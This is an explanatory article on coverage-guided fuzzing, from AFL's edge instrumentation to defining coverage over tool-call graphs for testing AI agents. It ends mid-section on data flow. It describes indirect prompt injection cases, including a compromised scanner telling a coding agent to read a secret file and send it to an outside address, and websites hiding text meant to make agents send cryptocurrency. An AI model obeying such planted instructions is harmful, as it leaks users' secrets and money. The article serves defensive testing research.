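# Coverage-guided fuzzing for tool-calling AI agents: defining coverage over tool-call graphs

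## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what a tool-calling agent does

Coverage-guided fuzzing is a method of automated software testing. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and keeps the inputs that make the program do something new, usually reaching a new branch of its code. AI agents that call tools are also programs, but they are harder to test because their runs vary and their tools return free text. What would testers have to define, measure and check before they could use new tool calls, and new transitions between calls, to guide the fuzzing of agents as new branches guide the fuzzing of ordinary code?

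The first fuzzers, in the early 1990s, fed programs random data and watched for crashes. Testers call this blackbox fuzzing because the fuzzer does not observe what happens inside the program. Its main weakness, as Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, is that a random change may get past a check in the program, but unless the program crashes at once, the fuzzer has no record of this and cannot build on it. Whitebox fuzzing analyses the code in depth, which makes it considerably slower. Greybox fuzzing uses light instrumentation, a few extra instructions in the program that record which parts of the code each run reaches.

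That record can greatly reduce the number of inputs a fuzzer has to try. Suppose a program reads four bytes and checks them one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. A blind fuzzer that draws all four at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. A fuzzer that detects each passed check, and always changes one random byte of the latest input to pass a new one, needs about 4,000, because it keeps each correct byte while it looks for the next. This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because the fuzzer then detects no progress until all four are right. In *AFL++*, Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues describe LAF-Intel, an add-on that restores the intermediate steps by splitting such comparisons into single-byte ones. For agents, a large part of the problem is determining whether they pass through comparable intermediate steps on the way to a harmful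 action, and whether tool calls reveal those steps.

The standard greybox fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and volunteers now develop as AFL++. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs greybox fuzzers on open-source projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), it has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

### The loop

AFL starts from one or more sample files that the tester supplies. These are the first seeds, and together with everything AFL later adds they make up the corpus, which AFL keeps as a queue. Slightly simplified, the cycle in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* goes like this:

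1. Take the next seed from the queue.
2. Trim it, by deleting pieces of the file for as long as the program's measured behaviour stays the same. Short files run faster, and a random change to a short file is more likely to hit a byte that matters.
3. Mutate the seed many times over, and run the program on each mutant.
4. Compare the coverage of each run with the coverage of all earlier runs together.
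5. If the run reached something new, add the mutant to the end of the queue as a seed. If not, throw it away. Mutants that crash or hang the program go into separate folders for a person to examine.
6. Return to the first step.

AFL's mutations are crude and use no knowledge of the file format. AFL flips bits, adds and subtracts small integers, and overwrites parts of the file with values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer the machine can hold. A later stage, called havoc, applies between 2 and 128 random changes on top of each other. If a whole pass through the queue finds nothing new, AFL also splices pairs of seeds together. This approach is practical because runs are fast. The AFL++ documentation recommends more than 500 executions a second, and its sample status screen shows 27.4 million executions after about eight and a half hours.

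A seed's energy is the number of mutants the fuzzer makes from it before moving on, and AFL sets this number with a score. The score is higher if the seed runs faster than average, covers more of the program, was found recently, or is many generations of mutation away from the original files. AFL also marks a subset of the corpus as favoured, choosing for each covered item the seed that is smallest and quickest to run. The favoured set is usually five to ten times smaller than the whole corpus. While it contains seeds that have not yet been fuzzed, AFL skips the rest of the corpus 99% of the time.

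AFL's fuzzing loop has no stopping condition. In *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, a walk-through posted to the tool's mailing list, Zalewski (2014) offered three milestones for deciding when to stop, the last of which is a week or so without any new path.

### What AFL records

Everything depends on what counts as new in the fourth step. The natural unit of code is the basic block, a stretch of instructions that always runs from beginning to end without branching. AFL does not record blocks, however. It records edges, meaning pairs of blocks that ran one directly after the other. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which Zalewski wrote for the original tool, boils the instrumentation down to three lines that run at every branch point. With simpler names for the variables, they are:

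```
current = BLOCK_NUMBER;
table[current ^ previous]++;
previous = current >> 1;
```

The first line loads the random number that the compiler assigned to the block the program has just entered. The second line combines it with the number stored from the previous block using XOR (written ^), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result is the position of a counter in a 64 kB table of 65,536 one-byte counters, which the program shares with the fuzzer, and the second line adds one to that counter. The third line shifts the current block's number one binary digit to the right and stores it for next time.

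The shift preserves the direction of the edge. If block A has the four-bit number 1100 and block B has 1010, then without the shift, A to B and B to A would both give 0110 and share a counter, and any block that loops back to itself would give 0000. With the shift, A to B gives 1100, B to A gives 1001, A to A gives 1010 and B to B gives 1111. The version of the code that Zalewski posted in December 2014 still lacked the shift.

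Because the block numbers are random, two different edges sometimes land on the same counter. The AFL++ whitepaper puts the share of colliding edges at 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% at 10,000 and 30% at 50,000. If a new edge lands on a counter that an old edge has already used, the fuzzer can miss it. The documentation for *afl-clang-lto*, a later AFL++ compiler mode, calls the problem underestimated, and the mode removes it by numbering the edges consecutively. Coverage for tool-calling agents should avoid collisions altogether, because 30 tools make at most 900 ordered pairs, and a table of that size needs no hashing.

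Each counter also records roughly how often the edge occurred in the run. AFL sorts these counts into eight buckets. Counts of one, two and three each have a bucket to themselves, and the other five buckets begin at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128. AFL treats a move from one bucket to another as new behaviour and ignores changes within a bucket. For example, running a piece of code twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL uses eight buckets because it can then track each one with a single bit of a byte.

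### Why AFL throws away some unique runs

Edge coverage can distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. The runs A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but only the second contains the edges BD, DC and CE. Zalewski argues in the whitepaper that security flaws more often come from unexpected transitions than from merely reaching a new block. He gives no figures, but the idea applies readily to agents. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be routine, but sending an email directly after reading a private file may not be.

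Edges also leave a good deal out, on purpose. The whitepaper illustrates this with three runs:

```
#1: A -> B -> C -> D -> E
#2: A -> B -> C -> A -> E
#3: A -> B -> C -> A -> B -> C -> A -> B -> C -> D -> E
```

AFL records the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE from the first run. The second run adds CA and AE, so AFL keeps its input. The third run takes a new path, more than twice as long as either of the others, but every pair in it is already recorded, so AFL discards its input under the rule for pairs.

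Hit counts change the result for the third run. AB and BC each occur three times in that run, and CA occurs twice. No earlier run had those counts, so the fuzzer would save the input under the bucket rule but not under the pair rule. Neither rule would save an input that led straight from A to E. Its path would also be new, but an earlier run already included AE once.

These losses are a tradeoff that lets AFL avoid path explosion. A loop that contains a single if-statement and runs twenty times has a handful of edges but about a million possible paths, because each iteration can take either branch. A fuzzer that kept one input for every distinct path would fill its corpus with near-copies and never get through the queue. AFL++ reports that with edges and buckets, the queue for most programs ends up with between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, of which new edges account for 10–30% and new hit counts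 for the rest.

AFL++ also has settings in between, which record the current block together with several of the blocks before it, up to sixteen in total. The fuzzer can then distinguish longer orderings, but it has more items to track. Anyone who defines coverage over tool calls must also choose between single calls, pairs, longer runs of calls and whole sequences.

### How much the feedback helps

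The whitepaper also directly compares feedback signals. Zalewski ran variants of AFL on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to text files, and started each from a dummy text file that was not a valid input. He included two blind sessions, one lasting a single round of testing and the other running for about as many executions as the guided sessions.

| Feedback | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input found |
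|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 156 | 163 | – |
| Blind fuzzing, short session | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of a valid format |
| Blind fuzzing, long session | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a valid format |
| Block coverage | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid file |
| Edge coverage | 1,452 | 2,070 | Valid file with one change |
| Edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 | Valid file with four changes |

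Fuzzing with block coverage reached nearly four times as many blocks as fuzzing with no feedback, and edge coverage reached 70% more blocks than block coverage. However, these figures are for one program and come from the tool's author.

In a second experiment in the same document, Zalewski started from a valid file and switched off all the random mutations, leaving only simple sequential ones. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks and full AFL reached 1,452, so AFL's advantage shrank from almost eight to one to about 1.3 to one. Full AFL found the only crash. Because both the starting file and the mutations changed, we can't tell which narrowed the gap, but a good starting input plausibly provided much of the benefit that feedback had provided before. This matters for agents because testers usually start with fluent text and a known attack template rather than random characters.

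Independent tests support some parts of AFL's design but not others. Fioraldi and colleagues changed one feature of AFL at a time and ran each variant on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking service, using 25 programs with known bugs, 23 hours per run and 20 runs per program. They scored the variants by bugs found, on a scale where 100 would mean matching the best variant on every program. AFL, which keeps any input that produces new coverage, scored 83, against 70 for a variant that kept only inputs with a higher total coverage score. Hit counts lowered AFL's score from 88 to 74. On a different set of 22 programs, which FuzzBench scores by code coverage, hit counts raised the score slightly, from 98.0 to 99.6. Their explanation is that eight buckets per edge make the fuzzer up to eight times as sensitive, and on some programs the extra sensitivity fills the corpus with nearly identical inputs.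 AFL's formula for energy did no better than chance, scoring 90.5 against 93.5 for energy drawn at random.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant on individual programs, even with 20 runs each, and many depended on the program. A finer signal can therefore make a fuzzer worse, and a plausible rule for assigning energy deserves credit only if it beats a random one. Both cautions matter more for agents, because repeating a long campaign 20 times costs far more.

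Recent work also raises doubts about how much further coverage-guided fuzzing can go on ordinary software. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to measure successive improvements to AFL++ and found that progress in reaching new code had largely stalled, in both AFL++ and two other fuzzers. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) examines whether AI coding agents that read the source code and write a custom input generator could make both mutation and coverage guidance unnecessary. Anyone fuzzing agents therefore needs a stricter baseline than random text. Coverage feedback has to improve on a capable language model that writes test inputs without it.

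### What a tool-calling agent does

A tool-calling agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the model. The model takes in text and produces text, which has no effect unless the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model outputs either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it outputs a request, the scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool request.

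*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the greybox loop to agents, uses Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, as its example. A user asks the agent to fix a reported bug and then scan the new code for security flaws. In a normal run, the agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, replaces the faulty code and calls the scanner. The scanner comes from an outside server that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents.

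The record of such a run is its trace. Anthropic uses the word for everything that happened, including the model's reasoning. For measuring coverage, it is more useful to define a trace as only the tool calls, in order, with their arguments and outputs. The bug-fixing run then has four kinds of call (search, read, replace, scan) and three transitions between different kinds, from search to read, read to replace, and replace to scan. Recording the calls takes little effort. Zhang and colleagues wrap each tool in a thin layer of code that logs its name and arguments before running the call unchanged.

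Anthropic also separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Testers need this distinction because agents have no equivalent of a crash. When a conventional program corrupts its memory, the operating system often kills it, and developers can add checks called sanitizers that make many silent errors visible. An agent that sends the user's passwords to a stranger still ends its run normally, so testers have to write an oracle, a check that determines whether the run counts as a failure.

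### The attack that testers look for

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, so that its owners can fix the weaknesses found. Attackers can target an agent in several ways. A malicious user can put instructions in the request itself, which is direct prompt injection. An attacker can also plant false entries in the memory that the agent keeps between sessions, or publish a harmful tool or plug-in and wait for people to install it.

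Most of the work on fuzzing agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read through a tool, such as a web page, an email, a document, or the output of a compromised service. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to the user. The attack can work because the scaffold gives the model tool outputs and the user's task as text in the same conversation, and the model has to work out which text to obey. In the Gemini CLI example, an attacker controls the scanner. It returns ordinary security warnings for a while, and then, instead of a scan result, it returns instructions to read a secret file and send its contents to an outside address.

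Such attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

Researchers usually study the attack in simulation. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use, has four artificial environments: office email and calendars, Slack messaging, travel booking, and banking. Each comes with ordinary user tasks, places where an attacker could write text, and a list of attacker goals, with a human-written check for each goal. A test campaign holds the user's task fixed and varies the planted text. Flipping bits, as AFL does, would turn English text into nonsense that a model will ignore, so Zhang and colleagues have a language model rewrite the text instead.

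Agent fuzzers also get far fewer runs. Zhang and colleagues allow at most 100 agent runs per campaign, with 8.7 attacker goals on average, or about a dozen runs per goal. AFL completes 100 runs in a fraction of a second. AFL can make progress even when nearly all of its mutants are useless, while an agent fuzzer on this budget needs useful information from almost every run. It therefore needs a richer signal than success or failure, but noise in that signal is also a concern. Most ordinary programs score 100% on AFL's measure of stability, which compares repeated runs on the same input, and agents behave less consistently.

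The table pairs the parts of AFL's loop with their closest candidate equivalents in an agent test. The second row is contentious. Testers could measure branch coverage of the scaffold directly, but mostly the same code runs whichever tool the model picks.

| Part of the loop | In AFL | Possible counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file, which AFL changes at the level of bits and bytes | Text planted where a tool will return it, which a language model rewrites |
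| Branch | A pair of consecutive code blocks, with a rough count | A tool call, or a transition from one call to the next |
| Crash | A fatal signal from the operating system | A positive result from a check written for one attacker goal |
| Execution | One run of the program, often under two milliseconds | One full run of the agent on a user's task, with repeated calls to the model |

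## What code coverage shows about an agent

Zhang and colleagues use the sequence of an agent's tool calls as their coverage signal, instead of recording which branches of the agent's code each run reaches, as AFL does. They argue that each branch in an ordinary program represents a distinct behaviour, whereas an agent's behaviour comes mostly from the neural network. For example, in Gemini CLI, `read_file` retrieves a file's contents and `write_file` changes the file, but they say the agent executes the same code for both.

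A minimal agent loop in Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, shows how this can happen. Slightly simplified, its core is:

```
for call in message.tool_calls:
    tool = TOOL_REGISTRY[call.function.name]
    args = json.loads(call.function.arguments)
    results.append(tool(**args))
```

The loop goes through the tool calls the model requested. For each one, it looks up the tool's function by name in a table, converts the arguments from text into data, and runs the function. The loop has no if-statement to choose the tool, so the same four lines run whether the call reads a file or deletes one.

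However, the last line passes control to the tool, and different tools have different code. Gemini CLI's *Tools API* documentation lists the read and write tools in separate source files. A fuzzer that instruments the tools as well as the scaffold would therefore record new edges the first time the agent wrote a file. Zhang and colleagues' example attack succeeded in a run that called a tool for fetching web pages, and this fuzzer would also have recorded new edges if that was the tool's first call. Their experiments compare tool-call feedback with no feedback, not with branch coverage, so they don't show how much worse branch coverage would do.

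Edge coverage of an agent's code can miss the order in which the agent calls its tools. Suppose one run reads a private file and then sends an email, while another sends the email first. In both runs, control returns to the loop after each tool call, so both contain the same edges (loop to read, read to loop, loop to send, send to loop), and each edge occurs equally often. Unless the tools' own code depends on the order, edge coverage cannot distinguish the two runs, although only the first could have leaked the file. Transitions between tool calls would distinguish them, because they connect the tools directly to each other.

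Code coverage also misses most differences in arguments. Reading a project's README and reading a file of passwords can run the same lines of code, because the path is only data. The problem is worst for agents with a single general-purpose tool. One leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop whose only tool is a command shell. The scaffold passes the commands for listing a directory, running tests and deleting a repository to the same function as text. Such agents can be highly capable. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives December 2025 leaderboard scores of 60.0% to 74.4% for the leading models of six families. Tool names alone would not help a fuzzer tell these agents' actions apart either, because every call has the same name.

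Code coverage is also harder to measure for tools from outside servers. When Gemini CLI connects to a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it registers the server's tools through one common wrapper. The tools' own code runs in another process, which may belong to someone else. A tester without access to that process can measure coverage only of the wrapper.

### Scaffold code that depends on the model

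The four-line loop also leaves out most of what a real scaffold does. It would fail if the model named a nonexistent tool or wrote malformed arguments. Real scaffolds check for these cases, and each check is a branch whose outcome depends on the model's output.

Xiong and colleagues measured how well developers test these branches. They chose ten open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider, Browser Use and OpenClaw, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a runnable test suite. The codebases ranged from 12,700 to 851,000 lines. Their analysis tool marks every statement that calls a model, then every statement that uses the result or runs only because of it, and follows these dependencies through the program until it finds no more. On average, this model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches.

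The developers' own tests reached, on average, 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in this code. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent.

To find out which decisions the tests missed, Xiong and colleagues drew a random sample of 700 branch conditions. Two annotators classified each condition by its job in the agent and, separately, by the kind of decision it makes. A condition is fully covered if the tests exercise all its outcomes, for example both true and false. The tests fully covered 25.57% of the conditions, partly covered 24.57% and never reached the remaining 49.86%. Coverage varied considerably by type:

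| Type of condition | What it deals with | Number in sample | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool action handling | Selecting and validating the calls that the model requests | 165 | 38.18% |
| Observation feedback | Processing what comes back from those calls | 87 | 18.39% |
| Error recovery | Continuing after a failure | 51 | 17.65% |
| Agent orchestration | Controlling the course of the run | 98 | 14.29% |
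| Policy guards | Allowing or refusing an action | 30 | 50.00% |

Policy guards come from the second classification, so they overlap with the other rows. Xiong and colleagues suggest that coverage is higher where testers can easily construct the necessary input. A tool call has a fixed format, so valid and invalid examples are easy to write. Error recovery depends on what happened earlier in the run, so a test has to recreate that history. The low figure for observation feedback matters for security because indirect prompt injection arrives through tool outputs.

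The figure for policy guards is based on only 30 conditions, and it does not show whether the real policy makes the right decisions. Developers can exercise both outcomes of a guard by replacing the policy with a stand-in that allows the action in one test and refuses it in another. These tests check only how the scaffold responds to a decision.

Tests can also run faulty code without detecting the fault. Xiong and colleagues planted small artificial faults in the model-dependent code and reran the tests, which caught only 33.60% of the faults on average. The tests never reached 38.36% of them and ran another 25.92% without failing.

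Kimi Code's high coverage suggests an efficient way to search this code. Its developers wrote reusable stand-ins for the model that return scripted replies, such as a finished answer or a tool call, in the format the scaffold expects. A fuzzer could mutate these replies without calling a real model. Runs would then be fast and mostly repeatable, which is much of what makes AFL practical. The drawback is that the fuzzer may test some replies that no real model would produce.

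Xiong and colleagues' own test generator, HarnessTester, repeatedly picks model-dependent code that existing tests have not reached and has a language model write a test for it. It gives the model rules and source code to help it create realistic replies, histories and tool results. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised average branch coverage of the model-dependent code by 25 percentage points. When Xiong and colleagues directed it to the locations of 250 past bugs, it exposed 43, compared with 15 without the help in creating realistic set-ups and 2 for the best rival tools. All these tools are designed to raise coverage, so much of the difference came from better test inputs.

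HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. One was a leak in Browser Use, which is meant to remove passwords and other secrets from its records before saving them. The code handled text, dictionaries and simple lists, but a secret in a list inside another list stayed in the saved file. This security fault is in a branch that depends on a model's tool call, and branch coverage is a sensible guide to finding it.

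### Fuzzing the tools' own code

Tools are ordinary functions with typed arguments, so coverage-guided fuzzing applies to them almost unchanged. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tests the boundary between the model, the orchestrator (the part of the scaffold that turns model output into calls) and the tool. It assumes that an attacker may influence any argument the model writes, and that the orchestrator checks an argument's format but not its safety, so the tool itself must guard against unsafe arguments.

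ToFu works on one tool at a time. It reads the description and argument list that the tool supplies to models. A language model uses these to select relevant checks from a library of 74 and to write about eleven starting inputs. For example, if the description says the tool opens files only within a workspace, ToFu selects a check for files outside it. Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, then mutates the arguments while keeping their format valid. For JavaScript tools, ToFu gets coverage from the JavaScript runtime. In Python tools, it also records operations such as opening a file, starting a process or contacting a network address, and the checks examine these records.

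ToFu does not use the language model in its fuzzing loop, so it can run a tool about 43 to 46 times a second, or about 2,600 times in the standard minute per tool. AFL usually runs much faster, but ToFu's total for one tool is still far more than the 100 agent runs that Zhang and colleagues allow for a whole campaign.

Ananto and colleagues tested 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools, of which about 1,500 executed in a typical full run. After removing false alarms and duplicates by hand, they counted 253 bugs, affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile input without making it safe for display, and in 58 the input could forge log entries. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted directory. The remaining 16 included seven ways to make a server contact addresses it should not and three ways to run commands on it. None of these bugs has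 to crash the tool, so AFL's usual oracle would have missed them.

Ananto and colleagues did not test ToFu without coverage feedback, so their experiments don't show how much coverage guidance contributed. They did remove several other parts in turn. Starting without seed inputs cut the number of candidate bugs by 43%, and removing the language model's selection of checks cut it by 28%. In longer runs on 34 servers, 56% of tools reached their final coverage within a minute. This suggests that much of ToFu's success came from good starting inputs, though 22 of the 253 bugs appeared only in the longer runs. A simpler method, having Claude Sonnet 5 review the tools without running them, was also competitive at identifying possible faults. It flagged 119 servers, 71 of which ToFu also flagged. ToFu's advantage is that it produces an input that demonstrates the fault.

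The coverage signal has gaps even for a single tool. A browser tool may be a few lines of code that pass instructions to Chromium, in which case ToFu measures almost none of the relevant code. Ananto and colleagues also leave stateful sequences of calls to future work. One call may create a resource that a second modifies and a third deletes, and some faults appear only when the calls occur in a certain order. The researchers propose linking the output of one tool to the arguments of another, but they consider choosing useful sequences from a large set of tools to be an open problem.

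### Which faults code coverage can lead to

Faults in parsers, error handling and tool implementations are common in this software. The dataset in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) contains 24 validated vulnerabilities in MCP servers, clients and development kits, mostly command injection, path traversal and remote code execution. All of them are in code that a fuzzer could in principle instrument. However, they come from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which is designed for defects in identifiable products, so they are weak evidence about how often agents make harmful choices.

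Coverage can lead a fuzzer to faulty code, but the fuzzer still needs inputs that trigger the fault and an oracle that recognises it. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three agent frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, and found 40 new bugs, 32 of which raised no error. Four existing test generators reached between 19% and 57% of the lines in the target code but reported no bugs. Weak oracles were only part of the reason, because Long and colleagues found just one genuine bug when they applied their own oracle and manual checks to 506 valid test failures from these tools.

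Some faults appear only when an agent's scaffold code mishandles a particular model response. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from two coding agents and two frameworks, and identified 255 that involved such faults. Of these, 71 were crashes, such as a parser failing on an unexpected reply, and conventional fuzzing is well suited to finding them. The largest group, with 108 reports, was silent errors.

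In one silent error, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when its scaffold automatically summarized the long conversation. The summary omitted the edits, so the agent started again with a new plan. Coverage could lead a fuzzer to the summarizing code, which runs only when a conversation gets long. But the same code can run whether or not the summary is complete, so coverage may not reveal the error. Even full coverage does not remove this problem. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found agents failing at their tasks in small applications where the tests had run every statement and branch.

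Code coverage is least useful when the agent makes a harmful choice among tools that each work correctly. According to Gemini CLI's *File system tools reference*, its file tools operate only within a root directory. Coverage feedback can help a fuzzer look for a path around that restriction. But suppose a secret file is inside the root directory, and the agent follows planted instructions to read it and send the contents to an outside address. Reading the file and fetching a web address are both permitted, and the scaffold carries out both calls as designed.

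A suitable oracle would still detect the completed leak, but finding an input that causes it is difficult. Suppose one version of the planted text gets the agent to read the secret but not to send it. That input is a promising seed because it achieves the first of the attack's two steps. But if earlier runs have read harmless files through the same code, the input reaches no new branch, and a fuzzer guided by code coverage discards it.

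## Choosing the nodes and edges of a tool-call graph

A fuzzer that records tool calls instead of branches may still discard that input, because if earlier runs have called the file-reading tool, its name isn't new either. Whether the fuzzer keeps the input depends on what the tester counts as new coverage. Researchers have built several different tool-call graphs under similar names.

Suppose an office assistant has four tools. `search_mail` takes a query and returns matching emails. `read_file` takes a path and returns the file's text. `send_mail` takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and `delete_file` takes a path. A tester could count any of the following:

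| What the tester counts | One item | Possible items for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | A tool that the agent has called at least once | 4 |
| Transitions | One call directly following another, or the first or last step of a run | 25 |
| Whole sequences | The complete order of calls in one run | 1,365 for runs of up to five calls |
| Permission edges | A rule on whether an agent may call a tool | 4 |
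| Data edges | The user's request or a tool's output supplying an argument of a call | 30 |

Tools are the nodes of a graph, and whole sequences are paths through it. Transitions, permissions and data flows are different kinds of edge.

### From single tools to whole sequences

*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse. It defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that a test suite has called at least once. This shows a tester which tools no test has called, but it gives a fuzzer little guidance. One ordinary run of the office assistant can call all four tools, after which the fuzzer has no new coverage to find.

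Transitions take longer to exhaust. The 25 in the table include transitions from an artificial start node and to an artificial end node. From start, the agent can go to any of the four tools or straight to end, which represents a run that calls no tool. From each tool, it can go to any of the four, including the same one again, or to end. Start and the four tools therefore have five exits each. Without the start and end nodes, a run with a single call would contain no transitions.

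There are far more whole sequences than transitions. Four tools give one empty sequence, 4 sequences of one call, 16 of two, 64 of three, 256 of four and 1,024 of five, for a total of 1,365. In general, k tools give (k + 1)² transitions and 1 + k + k² + … + kᴸ sequences of up to L calls. An agent with 30 tools has 961 possible transitions but about 25 million sequences of up to five calls, and many real tasks need more than five.

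*AgentAssay* also defines a finer kind of sequence, the decision path, which includes the steps where the agent reasons or replies as well as its tool calls. Two runs with identical tool calls count as different paths if one contains an extra reasoning step.

Permission edges describe what the developer has declared. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) defines a graph for systems of several agents, with edges that record which tools each agent may or must not call and which other agents it can hand work to. The office assistant is a single agent, so it has at most four such edges, one per tool. These edges are useful for checking that a ban on `delete_file` holds, but they have no order, so they do not distinguish reading a file before sending an email from reading it afterwards.

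### Which runs count as new

The choice between tools, transitions and sequences determines which inputs enter the corpus. Suppose a fuzzer with an empty record observes these three runs in order:

| Run | Calls | New tools | New transitions | New sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search, read, send | search, read, send | start→search, search→read, read→send, send→end | Yes |
| 2 | read, search, send | None | start→read, read→search, search→send | Yes |
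| 3 | read, send | None | None | Yes |

A fuzzer that looks for new tools keeps only the input from run 1. One that looks for new transitions keeps the inputs from runs 1 and 2, and one that looks for new sequences keeps all three.

Run 3, the shortest, goes directly from reading a file to sending an email. A fuzzer using transition coverage still discards it, because run 2 already started with a read and run 1 already went from reading to sending. As in AFL, a new path can consist entirely of edges already seen. The loss here is probably small, since the fuzzer still has the input from run 1, which also leads the agent from reading to sending.

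The order of the runs also affects which inputs the fuzzer keeps. If run 3 had come first, followed by runs 1 and 2, each would have added at least one transition, and the fuzzer would have kept all three.

These signals are nested. A run that calls a new tool must contain a new transition into that tool, and a run with a new transition must be a new sequence. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer keeps a prompt if it produces a new sequence. It assigns one mutation for each new signal, so a prompt gets one for a new sequence alone, two if it also adds a transition, and three if it adds a tool.

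Sequence novelty counts trivial changes as new. If the assistant searches the mailbox once in one run, twice in the next and three times in another, it produces three new sequences. Under transition novelty, the second run adds a search-to-search transition and the third adds nothing. On a budget of 100 runs, a fuzzer that treats nearly every run as new has almost the same corpus as a fuzzer with no feedback.

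### Longer windows and repeated calls

A tester can also record windows of n consecutive calls, which are a middle option between pairs and whole sequences. With a window of three, the fuzzer would save run 3, because no earlier run began by reading a file and then sending an email. But each extra call in the window multiplies the number of possible items by the number of tools. Leaving aside start and end, the office assistant has 16 possible pairs of calls, 64 triples and 256 windows of four. An agent with 30 tools has 900, 27,000 and 810,000.

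In practice, agents may produce only a small part of these combinations. There is a parallel in ordinary fuzzing. When a program calls the same function from two places, AFL records a branch inside that function the same way for both calls, while *Angora* (2018) records them separately. On real programs, this raised the number of distinct branches by as much as 7.21 times, and the fuzzer covered more code. The increase was still far below what the number of conceivable contexts would suggest.

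*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar for tools. Its premise is that many constraints between calls are local. For example, a booking tool makes sense soon after a search for flights. The paper therefore generates test tasks for agents by sampling tool sequences from a model that predicts each tool from the few before it.

That argument concerns which sequences are plausible, but the calls that make a sequence dangerous can be far apart. An assistant can read a secret file, search the mailbox twice and then send the secret. No window of three calls contains both the read and the send, and a longer window fails if the agent makes a few more searches. A simple remedy is to record that one tool ran at any time before another in the same run. This again gives only 16 ordered pairs for the office assistant, but it ignores everything that happened between the two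 calls.

Plain transition coverage also doesn't record how many times a call repeats. An assistant that reads two files in a row and one that reads fifty both cover the transition from `read_file` to itself, but the difference could matter a great deal if the user asked about only one document. AFL's hit counts would separate the two runs, because the first contains the transition once and the second 49 times.

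With AFL's eight hit-count buckets, the assistant's 25 transitions become 137 items. Each of the 16 transitions between tools can fall into any of the eight buckets, while the nine that involve start or end occur at most once per run. Many of the extra items would reflect the size of the task, since an assistant summarizing a folder will read as many files as the folder contains. Using hit counts also lowered AFL's bug-finding score on one set of programs. It is simpler to distinguish only between one occurrence and several, which gives 41 items.

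### Parallel calls

All of these definitions assume sequential calls, but a model can request several calls in a single reply, and the scaffold may run them at the same time. Suppose the assistant requests `search_mail` and `read_file` together and then sends an email. If the log lists calls in the order they finish, it will show the sequence of run 1 when the search is fast and that of run 2 when it is slow. The fuzzer would then treat a difference in network speed as a difference in the agent's behaviour.

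Testers can avoid this by always listing such calls in a fixed order, such as alphabetically. The trace is then repeatable, but it still contains a transition between two calls that had no order. Testers can also treat each batch of simultaneous calls as one node. Four tools can form 15 batches, even if no tool appears twice in a batch, so the number of possible transitions rises from 25 to 256.

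A better compromise is to draw an edge from every call in one batch to every call in the next. In the example, start leads to both the search and the read, and both lead to the email. The edges are the same whichever call finishes first, and the total stays at 25.

The choice matters because the model writes the arguments for every call in a batch before it receives any results, so no call can use another's output. The calls can still affect each other through shared files or records. If the assistant requests `read_file` and `delete_file` on the same path, the result depends on which runs first, and a tester looking for such faults would need to record the actual timing.

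### Following the data

Even a complete record of the order of tool calls doesn't show whether a run leaked data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check the time of a meeting in a file and then email a colleague an unrelated question. The assistant calls `read_file` and then `send_mail`. In another run, it calls the same two tools in the same order but copies the whole file into the email. The two runs have identical tools, transitions, windows and sequences, and differ only in whether the file's content reached the email.

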